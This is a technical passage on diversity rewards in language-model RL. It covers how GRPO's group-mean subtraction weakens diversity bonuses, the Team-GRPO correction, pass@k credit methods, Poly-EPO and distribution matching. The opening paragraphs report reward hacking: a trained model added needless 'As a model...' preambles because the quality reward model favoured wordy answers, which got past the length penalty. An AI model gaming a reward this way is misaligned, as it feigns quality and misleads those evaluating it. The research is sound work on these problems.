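A penalty works against an exploit if designers already know about it and a program can detect it. Language switching meets both conditions, though the right penalty strength varies between models. The switching was so severe with GLM-4-9B that the researchers raised the penalty at least a hundredfold.

The same model then learned an exploit that wasn't on the list. It began its answers with needless preambles such as "As a model...", because the reward model for quality tended to favour wordy answers. The length penalty didn't prevent this, since even a one-word answer has room for a long preamble before it reaches 512 tokens. The gate didn't prevent it either, because it relies on the same reward model. Removing the preambles raised the NoveltyBench quality score from 2.74 to 3.30, but the original model had scored 4.14, so the preambles explain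 only about 40% of the loss.

A penalty for preambles would stop that trick, but some bad answers can't be recognized by their form. When asked for a random reply to the chess opening 1. b3, the original model chose d5 almost every time. After training, the six roles gave more varied answers, but one replied with 2. d4, a move for White when it was Black's turn. That answer is short, in the right language and free of role numbers, so only a quality score that accounts for the rules of chess could penalize it.

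## Why subtracting the group mean can cancel a diversity reward

Even a perfect measure of difference is useless if the training update cancels it. Suppose a trainer samples two answers to each prompt and gives each one the reward

quality × (1 + 2 × distance)

where the distance is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Two answers of quality 0.8 earn 2.4 each if they differ and 0.8 each if they match. GRPO then subtracts the pair's mean reward, which is 2.4 in one case and 0.8 in the other, so every advantage is zero. The varied pair earned three times as much as the matching pair, but the model learns nothing from either.

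Under a diversity reward, unlike an absolute one, an unusual output also raises the rewards of the other outputs in its group. This raises the group mean, which the trainer subtracts from the unusual output's own reward. In November 2026, Gao and colleagues proved exactly how this effect changes the update.

### Own reward and externality

The proof divides the effect of an output y into two parts. Its own value, own(y), is the expected reward for y itself. Its externality, ext(y), is the expected total reward for the other K−1 outputs when y is in the group. The proof assumes that the model draws the outputs independently and that an output's reward doesn't depend on the order of the others.

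Let s(y) stand for ∇ log π(y), the direction that makes y more likely, and let R be the group's total reward. The designer wants to maximize J, the expected mean reward of the group. The probability of drawing a whole group is the product of K separate probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is the sum of the K directions:

∇J = (1/K) × E[R × (s(y_1) + … + s(y_K))]

All K terms have the same expectation, because the outputs come from the same model. The gradient is therefore E[R × s(y_1)]. The total R consists of the first output's own reward plus the rewards of its groupmates, which gives

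∇J = E[(own(y) + ext(y)) × s(y)]

So the true gradient gives the externality a weight of +1.

Suppose the trainer scores each output by its own reward minus a baseline b that is independent of the group, such as an average from other prompts. The baseline cancels on average, as it does for absolute rewards, so the expected update follows E[own(y) × s(y)] and gives the externality a weight of 0.

The leave-one-out baseline does depend on y, through the groupmates' rewards. It no longer cancels, and the expected update becomes

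E[(own(y) − ext(y)/(K−1)) × s(y)]

GRPO without the division by σ gives the same result multiplied by (K−1)/K. The externality has a weight of −1/(K−1), so GRPO penalizes an output for raising its groupmates' rewards, whereas the true gradient rewards it for this. With absolute rewards, the externality is the same for every output and cancels, so all three updates agree.

When a reward's formula doesn't contain the model's parameters, the first equation above is justified, and every output gets credit for the whole group's reward. GAPO's reward meets this condition, and Anschel and colleagues had argued that this keeps the update unbiased. But the condition isn't enough, because GAPO credits each output only with its own reward and then subtracts the group mean.

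*Sample What You Say* had already proved a special case in September 2026. It showed that, for one reward that trains a model to match a given distribution, subtracting the group mean adds a push towards fewer answers, weighted by 1/K.

### Three games

The three weights correspond to three games in which each output is one player's move.

| Weight on the externality | Game | A player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
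| +1 | Team | The group's total reward |
| 0 | Individual | The player's own reward |
| −1/(K−1) | Tournament | The player's own reward minus the average of the others' |

A move that loses a player 1 point and gives the others 2 points is worth making in the team game but not in the individual game. Training in the individual game settles at a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

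The tournament's payoffs always add up to zero, so a player can gain as much by lowering the others' average as by raising its own reward. Gao and colleagues compare this to natural selection in a small population, where an animal can benefit from what biologists call spite, which is harming its competitors even when it also does itself some harm.

The spite weakens as the group size K grows, because −1/(K−1) approaches 0. This moves GRPO closer to the individual game, but it never reaches the team game.

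### How much of a bonus survives

Suppose a model answers A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and each output's reward is the share of the other outputs in its group that give a different answer. The expected reward is 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so B's own value is 0.6 higher. B's externality is also 0.6 higher, because a difference between two outputs adds the same amount to both of their rewards. The table shows how strongly each update favours B over A.

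| Update | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient (own + externality) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Baseline independent of the group (own only) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| GRPO (own − externality/(K−1)) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.51 |

The same reasoning works for any symmetric bonus based on pairs, meaning one in which the distance from y to y′ adds as much to one reward as to the other. The true gradient gives such a bonus a weight of 2, and GRPO gives it 1 − 1/(K−1), so GRPO retains this share:

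(K − 2) / (2(K − 1))

The share is 0 for K = 2, 1/3 for K = 4 and 3/7 for K = 8, and it stays below one half for any group size. For a symmetric bonus that depends on m outputs at a time, the share is (K−m)/(m(K−1)), so a bonus based on triples retains 5/21 of its weight in a group of eight. If every member gets the same score for the group as a whole, subtracting the mean removes that score completely.

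This loss changes where training ends up. Gao and colleagues considered four options of quality 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, plus a bonus equal to the share of groupmates that chose a different option. Training comes to rest when every option still in use has the same value of

quality + w × (1 − its probability)

where w is 2 for the true gradient, 1 for an independent baseline and (K−2)/(K−1) for GRPO. The table gives the resulting probability of each option.

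| Update | Quality 1 | Quality 0.5 | Quality 0.2 | Quality 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.537 | 0.287 | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| Independent baseline | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 0.792 | 0.208 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test these predictions, they trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four lettered options and read its probabilities directly from the network. In each of the 12 runs with an exact prediction, the absolute errors over the four options added up to at most 0.018.

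This also explains why GAPO worked. When all valid answers are equally good, the bonus has no quality difference to overcome, so even a weakened bonus leads the model to choose evenly among them. GAPO trained with groups of 32, which retain 48% of the bonus.

### When a larger coefficient helps

If GRPO retains a third of a bonus, the designer can try tripling it. For a symmetric bonus based on pairs, multiplying the coefficient by 2(K−1)/(K−2) restores the correct balance. The multiplier is 3 for K = 4 and 7/3 for K = 8. In the experiment with four options, tripling the bonus with K = 4 gave probabilities of 0.538, 0.286, 0.130 and 0.046, close to those the true gradient gave.

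No multiplier works for K = 2. Under the reward at the start of this section, the advantage of the first answer is

½ × (quality 1 − quality 2) × (1 + 2 × distance)

Answers of quality 0.9 and 0.7 get advantages of +0.1 and −0.1 if they match in content, and +0.3 and −0.3 if they differ. The bonus therefore makes training suppress the weaker answer more strongly when its content differs, and a larger coefficient makes this worse. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't help, because with two outputs it leaves only the sign of the advantage.

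Multiplying distance by quality also distorts the gradient in larger groups, because the distance between a good answer and a poor one then adds more to the good answer's reward than to the poor one's. GRPO rewards an output for being good and different, but penalizes it for increasing the rewards of good groupmates. A larger bonus coefficient increases both effects, so it generally can't restore the true gradient.

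### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each output with its effect on the whole group. For K of 3 or more, the advantage is

A_k = R(whole group) − K/(K−1) × R(group without output k)

The second term uses rewards recalculated with output k removed from the group. The result is K times the change that output k makes to the group's mean reward. Since the second term does not depend on output k, it is a valid baseline, and the expected update follows the true gradient.

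We can add the quality and difference scores for the same four programming jokes. Suppose the two "bug" jokes have a quality of 0.9 and the other two have 0.4.

| | Reward | GRPO advantage | Group mean without it | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each "bug" joke | 1.57 | +0.08 | 1.57 | −0.33 |
| Each other joke | 1.40 | −0.08 | 1.40 | +0.33 |

The mean reward of the whole group is 1.48. Removing a "bug" joke raises the mean and removing one of the other jokes lowers it, so the two methods have opposite effects.

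With two outputs, removing one leaves nothing to compare the other with. In that case, Team-GRPO gives each output the pair's total reward minus an estimate of that total. The estimate is based on the other output and on other prompts. In the opening example, the total is 4.8 when the answers differ and 1.6 when they match. If the estimate is 3.2, each output's advantage is +1.6 when the answers differ and −1.6 when they match, whereas GRPO gave zero in both cases.

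When the reward uses distances between pairs, the trainer has already calculated everything Team-GRPO needs. If a judge scores the group as a whole, the method needs K more calls to the judge.

The updates are noisier than GRPO's. Gao and colleagues calculated the variance for one diversity bonus, after adjusting for step size. It was 1.7 times that of the leave-one-out baseline for K = 4, 2.1 times for K = 8 and 1.1 times for K = 16. For K = 3 it was 5.3 times, because removing one output leaves only two. When the variance is 2.1 times as high, the trainer needs about twice as many prompts per step for equally steady updates. But more prompts would not fix GRPO, because its expected update differed from the true gradient by 39% to 86% of the gradient's size.

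### Difference rewards

Team-GRPO applies an older idea from systems of many learning agents, such as routers that direct traffic through a network. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* points out that giving every agent the team's total reward makes learning slow, because each agent's effect is hard to detect among everyone else's. The paper compares this to stock options, which motivate employees better in a small company, where people can see how their work affects the share price.

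Their solution, a difference reward, subtracts from the team's reward a quantity that does not depend on the agent's own action. Any change of action that raises the agent's reward therefore raises the team's reward. One version, which *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls the "wonderful life utility", subtracts the reward the team would have received without the agent. Another, the aristocrat utility, subtracts the team's average reward over the actions the agent might have taken.

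Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* that the aristocrat utility leaves the expected update of a shared team reward unchanged because it acts as a baseline. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes the same argument for agents that work together and gives a condition under which subtracting the baseline reduces noise.

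In many multi-agent problems, estimating the result without one agent requires a simulator or a learned model of the reward. With sampled texts, the trainer can delete one and recalculate. Wolpert and Tumer found that subtracting the result for an average action usually works better than subtracting the result without the agent. Similarly, Gao and colleagues found that, for pairs, estimating the missing output's contribution instead of setting its diversity to zero reduced the average squared advantage from 0.145 to 0.056.

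### Matching a population's answers

GlobalOpinionQA is a collection of survey questions with the answers that people in many countries gave. Gao and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and trained it to give each answer as often as people there do. Each output's reward was

2 × (share of people who gave that answer) − (share of groupmates that gave it)

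The average reward is highest when the model's probabilities match the survey. With K = 2, however, the penalty for a shared answer affects both outputs equally, so subtracting the mean cancels it. Only the survey share remains, so the most common survey answer is always the best choice. If the survey shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%, the theory predicts that GRPO will end at 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. Even with K = 8, it predicts 67.5%, 32.5%, 0% and 0%.

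Training ran for 200 steps on 32,372 question-country pairs, with 256 outputs per step regardless of group size. The test used 1,154 pairs from 510 new questions. The error is the sum of squared differences between the model's probabilities and the survey shares, and it was 0.197 before training.

| Update | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

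With pairs, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of its answers were the same. Dividing by σ made little difference, with an error of 0.508. A baseline independent of the group gave an error of 0.131, which was between those of the other two methods, as predicted.

This is strong evidence that the update causes the failure, because both methods used the same reward and number of outputs. The reward also contained the correct survey shares, so missing information can't explain why a model ended up further from them.

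### Varied answers to open-ended requests

The second experiment used the reward from the start of this section, with graded scores for both quality and distance. A reward model scored quality, and distance was the average embedding distance from the other answers in the group. Gao and colleagues trained the same model on 4,000 real user prompts for 150 steps, repeating each setting three times. They then sampled ten answers to each of 400 NoveltyBench prompts.

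| Training | Utility | Distinct answers | Quality of the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.01 | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 3.44 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.61 | 4.56 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 4.12 | 3.51 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 8 | 4.68 | 4.55 | 8.70 |

GRPO gave better single answers than Team-GRPO, by 0.53 points with pairs and 0.37 with groups of eight, but Team-GRPO gave better sets of answers. Team-GRPO produced only slightly more distinct answers than the original model, so it mostly improved quality without the usual loss of variety.

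When asked for a random prime between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on pairs chose 23 in seven of ten answers, while the Team-GRPO model gave six different primes.

Increasing the weight on distance from 0.25 to 2 reduced the variety of GRPO's training pairs, as the formula for two outputs predicts. The best GRPO setting with pairs reached a utility of 3.83, below the untrained model. Team-GRPO with a weight of 0.25 reached only 3.84, because the best policy with such a small bonus is close to one trained only on quality.

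GRPO had also moved the model further from its starting point, which might itself have reduced variety. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal distances from the original model, Team-GRPO still led by 0.84 in utility and 1.12 in distinct answers.

The reward model and NoveltyBench's scorer come from the same family, so a shared bias could have affected the results. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, therefore grouped and scored answers to 100 of the prompts. With pairs (K = 2), it gave Team-GRPO a utility of 2.71 and GRPO 2.10. With groups of eight (K = 8), it gave them 2.61 and 2.35. Team-GRPO's advantage is real for this model and reward, but K = 2 is the worst case for GRPO, so the K = 8 results are a better guide to ordinary training.

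### Why DARLING worked anyway

Li and colleagues subtracted the group mean in DARLING and still preserved variety. They used groups of eight, a size at which the loss from subtracting the mean can be small. In Gao and colleagues' exact calculation for a reward of quality times distance, GRPO reaches 96% of the best possible group reward with groups of eight and 83% with groups of two.

The figure depends on the coefficient and on how quality and difference are measured. A separate calculation with DARLING's yes-or-no measure of difference gives 93% with K = 8, or 99.8% with the best coefficient. With graded quality and embedding distances, GRPO reaches only 70% with the default coefficient and 96% with the best one.

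DARLING's formula probably helps too, because it multiplies quality by the difference score without first adding 1 to that score. If all the answers in a group are equally good, their rewards differ only in distance, and GRPO weakens every advantage by the same factor, so the direction of the update is exactly right when K is above 2. In Gao and colleagues' reward, the added 1 creates a separate reward for quality, which keeps its full strength while the bonus for distance shrinks. This may be one reason their GRPO runs with K = 8 lost variety and DARLING did not, though the two studies also used different models and measures of distance.

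DARLING's success is therefore consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show that GRPO was the best way to use the reward, because Li and colleagues did not compare DARLING with a corrected update. The theory also predicts that DARLING would lose its benefit with only two outputs per prompt.

Larger groups do not always help. When the reward was an output's correctness multiplied by the number of strategies in its group, GRPO reached 67% of the optimum with a group size of K = 2 but only 44% with K = 8, because it settled on a single correct strategy. Across six kinds of reward and three group sizes, GRPO never did better than an update with an independent baseline.

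### Rewards with a constant total

The true gradient is sometimes the wrong target. Suppose each output's reward is the share of its groupmates that it beats. Every comparison produces one winner, so the rewards in a group of K always add up to K/2 and average one half, whether the outputs are all excellent or all poor. The gradient of the expected mean reward is therefore zero.

A better output still earns a higher reward, so the incentive to improve individual outputs remains. But it also lowers the total reward of the other outputs in its group by exactly the amount it gains. GRPO subtracts this negative effect, which strengthens the incentive by a factor of K/(K−1), or 8/7 for K = 8. Under Team-GRPO, the gains and losses would cancel, so every output would have an advantage of exactly zero and the model would learn nothing.

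The same applies to the ranks Niu and colleagues used inside GRPO. The designer wants a tournament here, because the win rate is a proxy for a quality that has no absolute scale.

When a reward combines win rates with a symmetric diversity bonus, GRPO strengthens the win rate and weakens the bonus. With K = 4, the win rate's weight relative to the bonus is twice what the designer chose.

A method designed for cooperation can also have a constant total. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* that GRPO makes outputs compete. Their method measures how many different directions the correct solutions cover in an embedding space. It shares the credit among those solutions by Shapley value, which averages each solution's contribution over every order in which the solutions could have been added to the group. It then rescales the credits so they add up to the number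 of correct solutions.

Suppose four solutions are correct and three of them share a strategy. Under one setting of the method, each of the three gets about 0.89 and the fourth gets 1.33. These rewards total 4, as they would if all four solutions were identical. The true gradient of the group's reward is therefore the gradient of plain accuracy, which doesn't push towards variety. That push comes only from rewarding each solution for its own share of the total, and subtracting the mean strengthens it. Chen and colleagues also divide by σ, so this analysis is only approximate for their experiments. On Qwen3-4B, their method averaged 46.9% on five maths benchmarks, 8 points more than DAPO.

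They also criticize leave-one-out credit, which Team-GRPO uses. If three solutions share a strategy, removing any one of them barely lowers the group's reward, so each gets little credit for a strategy that may be valuable. The objection is fair if the aim is to divide credit by merit. For training, though, the small credit is correct, because one more copy would add little to the group. In groups where only one solution uses the strategy, that solution gets full credit.

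### Which weight should a designer want?

A weight of +1 suits tasks where the set of outputs matters, such as giving a user ten suggestions, simulating a survey that reflects a whole population, or making many attempts when one success is enough.

A weight of 0 makes sense if each output should earn its own reward with its groupmates held fixed. Gao and colleagues give an exact method for this case too, in which the trainer subtracts from each output's reward the average of its groupmates' rewards, recalculated as if that output were absent. If users will see only one answer and variety has no other purpose, removing the diversity reward is simpler than relying on GRPO to cancel it.

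Gao and colleagues argue that no designer would want to reward an output for lowering its groupmates' rewards. Their argument is convincing for diversity rewards, but for win rates, the negative weight on groupmates' rewards only changes the size of the update.

However, a weight of +1 can reward nonsense. Suppose three of four outputs are identical answers of quality 1, and the fourth is nonsense of quality 0, unlike the others. If the reward at the start of this section uses the average distance from groupmates, each good answer earns 1.67 and the nonsense earns 0. GRPO gives the nonsense an advantage of −1.25. Team-GRPO gives it +1 and each good answer −0.33, because the nonsense raises the good answers' average distance from their groupmates.

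Team-GRPO follows the reward correctly here, but the reward is flawed. Multiplying by quality stops a bad output from earning a bonus for itself, but doesn't stop it from raising the bonuses of other outputs. Answer quality still improved in the NoveltyBench experiment, so the problem didn't dominate there. A designer can avoid the problem by counting only differences from other valid outputs. The nonsense then gets −1 under Team-GRPO, and each good answer gets +0.33.

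## Rewarding a set of outputs as a whole

Some goals apply only to a set of outputs. A user may want at least one of eight proofs to be correct, or simulated coin flips that come up heads 60% of the time. The obvious reward, which gives every output the score of its whole group, gives the model no learning signal under GRPO, because subtracting the group mean cancels a score that every output shares. In a ten-step pilot run for *Sample What You Say*, every update was exactly zero.

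One fix is to compare several sets. The same researchers drew 256 outputs per prompt, split them into four subgroups of 64, and gave each output its subgroup's score minus the average of the four scores. The signal is no longer zero, but it is crude because all 64 outputs in a subgroup get the same credit, whether or not they improved its score. When the task was to match a stated distribution, this training left the typical error unchanged on most of the training distributions. The methods below instead estimate what each output contributes to the sets that contain it.

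### Credit for pass@k

Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, train directly for pass@k. They sample n answers, usually more than k, and consider every set of k that those answers can form. If c of the n answers are correct, the share of sets with at least one correct answer is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. An answer's weight is the share of all the sets that both contain it and succeed:

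- correct answer: k/n
- wrong answer: k/n × the chance that k−1 of the other answers include a correct one

Suppose n = 4, k = 2 and one answer is correct. The four answers form six pairs. The correct answer belongs to three of them, and all three succeed, so its weight is 3/6 = 0.5. Each wrong answer also belongs to three pairs, but only the pair with the correct answer succeeds, so its weight is 1/6, or about 0.167.

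A wrong answer's credit comes entirely from the other answers in its set, and any other answer in its place would have received at least as much. The credit therefore acts like a baseline, so it cancels on average and mainly adds noise. Walder and Karkhanis say that this credit encourages exploration, which is misleading.

Later estimators remove that noise. The table shows three kinds of credit for the same four answers. All three give the same expected update.

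| Credit | Correct answer | Each wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs that contain the answer and succeed | 0.5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| The same, minus the partners' own successes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MaxPO | 0.5 | −0.167 | 0 |

Walder and Karkhanis used the second kind in their experiments. It credits an answer only for turning a failing set into a successful one. It also works for graded scores, where the goal is max@k, the expected best score among k answers. An answer's reward is then the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the other answers in the set.

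This credit is never negative, so updates still depend heavily on which answers happened to be drawn. MaxPO, the method in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, subtracts a baseline from each answer's credit, using the average credit of the other answers. Those other credits depend partly on comparisons with the answer itself, which would make the baseline invalid, so MaxPO first recalculates them as if that answer had never been drawn.

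The result is k/n times the difference between the average success of sets that contain the answer and the average success of sets that don't. For the correct answer this is 0.5 × (1 − 0), and for a wrong one it is 0.5 × (1/3 − 2/3). Team-GRPO likewise compares the group's reward with and without each output.

On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MaxPO reduced the variance of the updates by 77.4% on average compared with Walder and Karkhanis's method. Across five maths benchmarks, it improved pass@256 by 2.4% on that model and by 5.2% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

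### What pass@k training changes

If p is the chance that one answer is correct, pass@k is 1 − (1−p)^k. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out that its gradient is

k(1−p)^(k−1) × ∇p

This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt's difficulty. With k = 8, the number is 3.8 for a prompt with p = 0.1 and 0.06 for one with p = 0.5. Pass@k training gives nearly solved prompts almost no weight, unlike GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation.

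On any single prompt, pass@k training pushes the model in the same average direction as ordinary training, and it gives no extra reward for finding a second correct method. It can still preserve variety indirectly, because it makes smaller updates once the model can solve a prompt. Song and colleagues found that when a model loses variety on solved prompts, it also loses variety on unsolved ones, so reducing the updates early could help with both.

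Walder and Karkhanis trained Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with 16 answers per prompt. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@16, as percentages, on problems held out from training. The puzzles are an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning.

| Model and task | Trained for pass@1 | Trained for pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, maths | 22.2, 42.6 | 20.7, 48.4 |
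| Llama, maths | 51.2, 56.8 | 48.6, 61.9 |
| Gemma, programming | 37.7, 61.0 | 35.8, 71.9 |
| Llama, programming | 67.4, 72.8 | 63.6, 79.3 |
| Gemma, puzzles | 2.0, 8.2 | 26.7, 44.5 |
| Llama, puzzles | 3.3, 8.0 | 29.7, 43.1 |

In maths and programming, training for pass@8 lowered pass@1 by 1.5 to 4 points and raised pass@16 by 5 to 11 points. On the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled, it greatly improved both. Over the whole of ordinary training, Gemma found a correct answer to only 12% of its training puzzles, compared with 84% when trained for pass@8. A likely reason is that ordinary training concentrated the model on the few puzzles it could already solve.

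The drop in pass@1 may also be avoidable. In one experiment, Walder and Karkhanis trained with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switched to k = 1. The final model matched an ordinarily trained model on pass@1 and beat it on pass@k for every larger k they tested.

### Scoring a set for success and variety

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) scores a set by multiplying its average reward by its variety, which is the share of its members that are distinct. The variety is zero if all the members do the same thing. A wrong answer can share in the score of a successful set, whereas under DARLING it gets no reward.

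They tested the objective on agents that follow instructions such as "fetch a ball" in simulated grids of rooms. From selected points in a game, the program played eight continuations and grouped them into sets of four. Each action taken at one of these points received its set's score minus the average score of the sets. Two continuations counted as distinct if they visited different rooms. Elsewhere in the game, the agent learned by ordinary Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

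Across 50 combinations of layout and instruction, the new method succeeded more often than PPO on all five kinds of task. When picking up objects, it succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 33.4% for PPO and 39.8% for REINFORCE. Adding a count bonus to REINFORCE raised its success rate on that task to 56.0% and put it slightly ahead of the new method on two others. The new method's lead was clearer when the agents started from unfamiliar rooms. In that setting, it succeeded 60.6% of the time on the task of going to an object, while no other method exceeded 41.3%.

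Under this objective, four identical successes score zero, the same as four failures. The agents may have stayed accurate partly because ordinary PPO training still rewarded success during the rest of the game.

### Poly-EPO

Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, adapted the method to language models. They sample eight answers per prompt, and a language-model judge groups the answers by strategy. The program then forms every possible set of a chosen size k. A set's score is

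(share of answers that are correct) × (number of different strategies / k)

A set of identical correct answers now scores 1/k instead of zero. An answer's credit is the average score of the sets that contain it, minus the average score of all the sets.

Orney and colleagues distinguish this from leave-one-out methods, which they say break the credit that members of a set should share. But when the program uses every possible set, a little algebra shows that their credit equals

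(1 − k/n) × (average score of sets with the answer − average score of sets without it)

Apart from a constant factor, this is MaxPO's formula. Poly-EPO therefore divides the credit the same way as pass@k training but scores a set differently.

That score can favour wrong answers. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and use the same strategy, while the eighth is wrong and uses a different one. With k = 4, a set without the wrong answer scores 1 × 1/4 = 0.25, and a set with it scores 3/4 × 2/4 = 0.375. The average over all 70 sets is 0.3125. The wrong answer gets a credit of +0.0625 and each correct one gets −0.009, so training makes the wrong answer more likely.

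Orney and colleagues intend this, arguing that a model should keep working on a promising strategy even if its first attempts fail. A model writing a program may need several tries before a faster algorithm passes its tests, and a reward for correctness alone would drive the model back to the slow algorithm it already knows. The argument is reasonable early in training, but the judge groups strategies without assessing whether they could ever work, and the incentive remains after the model has mastered the problem.

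In the worst case, a problem has only one correct strategy and every wrong answer uses a new one. If a share w of the model's answers are wrong, the expected score of a set of four is

(1 + 2w − 3w²) / 4

This is highest at w = 1/3, so the ideal policy would be wrong a third of the time. The effect is weaker when wrong answers share strategies or when the problem has several correct ones. With k = 2 it disappears, and the ideal policy in this worst case is always correct.

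Orney and colleagues used Poly-EPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base on about 53,000 maths problems and tested it on six maths benchmarks. They compared it with GRPO and with a version of GRPO that added a bonus for answers in small strategy groups. With 32 or more attempts, the untrained model began to overtake both versions of GRPO. Poly-EPO gained more from extra attempts, improving pass@k by up to 20%. Under majority voting, Poly-EPO matched or beat the others, even though its votes were more spread out.

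The number of strategies among GRPO's correct answers began to fall after about 200 training steps. It stayed level with the added bonus and rose steadily with Poly-EPO. In two simpler tasks with endless correct solutions, such as finding a pair of numbers that satisfies an equation, Poly-EPO found more than five times as many successful strategies as GRPO.

The pass@k results are the best evidence. The strategy counts in the maths runs are weaker, because the judge that produced them also supplied the reward. The comparison with the added bonus is useful because both methods used the same judge, but it doesn't show that scoring whole sets caused the improvement. The bonus went through GRPO's usual update, which can weaken a diversity reward by subtracting the group mean, while Poly-EPO's credit avoids that problem.

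### Matching a stated distribution

Sometimes the designer knows exactly how varied the outputs should be. For example, a prompt may describe a coin that lands on heads 60% of the time and ask for one flip. The model's probability of answering heads can be right or wrong, even though no single flip can be.

Let q(x) be the target share of outcome x, and p(x) the model's probability of producing it. *Sample What You Say* measures the mismatch by the squared distance

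D = Σ (p(x) − q(x))²

The direction that reduces D fastest is

−∇D = Σ 2(q(x) − p(x)) ∇p(x)

Since ∇p(x) equals p(x) ∇ log p(x), this sum is the average of 2(q(x) − p(x)) ∇ log p(x) over the model's own samples. The multiplier 2(q(x) − p(x)) is the credit each output should get. The trainer usually can't observe p(x), so it substitutes the share of the other samples that gave the same outcome. The paper calls the result the witness advantage, after the "witness function" that statisticians use to show where two distributions differ.

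Suppose the target is 60% heads and 40% tails, and five flips give four heads and one tail. For each head, three of the other four flips are heads, so its credit is 2(0.6 − 0.75) = −0.3. For the tail, none of the other flips is a tail, so its credit is 2(0.4 − 0) = +0.8. GRPO then subtracts the group mean of −0.08, which leaves −0.22 for each head and +0.88 for the tail.

The witness advantage itself includes the full factor of 2 on the share of matching groupmates. The survey reward of Gao and colleagues subtracted that share only once and relied on Team-GRPO to supply the rest.

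### Why an output must not count itself

If each flip counted itself, the four heads would have a share of 4/5 and the tail a share of 1/5. The credits would be −0.4 and +0.4.

Every output matches itself, which adds 1/5 to every share. This constant cancels on average, like any fixed baseline. The remaining error is that the formula divides matches with the other samples by five instead of four. Each head matches three of the four others, a share of 0.75, but dividing by five gives 0.6. This makes common outcomes look less common than they are, so the formula penalizes them too little and pushes the model towards repeating itself.

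This push is proportional to one over the group size. Subtracting the group mean adds a similar push, and including the output in its own reference set nearly doubles it. With groups of 64, the two effects together could move the ideal policy up to 3.2 percentage points from the target, compared with 1.6 points when each output is left out of its own reference set. These limits are measured in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities.

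### How well the model learned to sample

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that could usually name a distribution correctly but couldn't sample from it. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, it gave heads a probability of 0.678 before training and 0.041 afterwards. Training removed most of the error, but heads were still eight times too likely. The reward does little to correct the remaining error because it depends on the absolute gap between the model's probability and the true one. At a probability of 0.041, the average credit for heads is only 2(0.005 − 0.041) = −0.072.

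The training set had 80 targets from five families of distributions, such as coin flips and counts of rare events. The test set had 100 targets from five new families, such as the highest roll among several dice. The error below is total variation minus the total variation a perfect sampler would have after the same number of draws. The last two columns show accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and IFEval, a test of following instructions.

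| Method | Error on new families | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best sampling temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Supervised training on the correct probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Witness advantage | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

Sampling temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Supervised training fitted the training targets better than the witness advantage did, but it damaged the model's other abilities. Some of that damage may be due to the supervised training's settings, which included a higher learning rate and no penalty for moving away from the original model.

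The 36% reduction in error on new families was uneven. The error fell from 0.606 to 0.139 on one family and didn't fall at all on another. In a separate set of runs, a model trained on a single distribution reduced the average error by 33%, about as much as a model trained on fifteen families. The single-distribution model's gains came mostly from two families, and it did worse than the untrained model on two others. So a lower average error doesn't prove that a model has learned to follow whatever distribution the prompt describes.

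The size of the credit mattered for rare outcomes. The researchers tried a version that gave an output +1 if its outcome was too rare among the other samples and −1 if it was too common. This worked about as well as the full witness advantage on most families. But with groups of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% gets positive credit on average until its probability reaches about 1.1%, because most groups won't contain another copy. On a family with many rare outcomes, total variation ended at 0.60 with this version and 0.10 with the full witness advantage.

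### How much variety is ideal?

The three objectives imply different ideal policies. Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, which count as different strategies.

| Objective | Ideal policy |
|---|---|
| pass@k | Any mixture of A and B, including A every time |
| Success times variety | A and B equally often, perhaps with some wrong answers that use new strategies |
| Witness advantage | A and B in the stated proportions, such as 90% and 10% |

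Under pass@k, variety is useful only while the model is unsure of the answer. Pass@k suits tasks with a reliable checker, where the user needs one success. Multiplying success by variety makes sense when the user wants several methods, or when the model is stuck and needs to try new ones. The witness advantage requires a known target and a list of outcomes short enough for samples to match.

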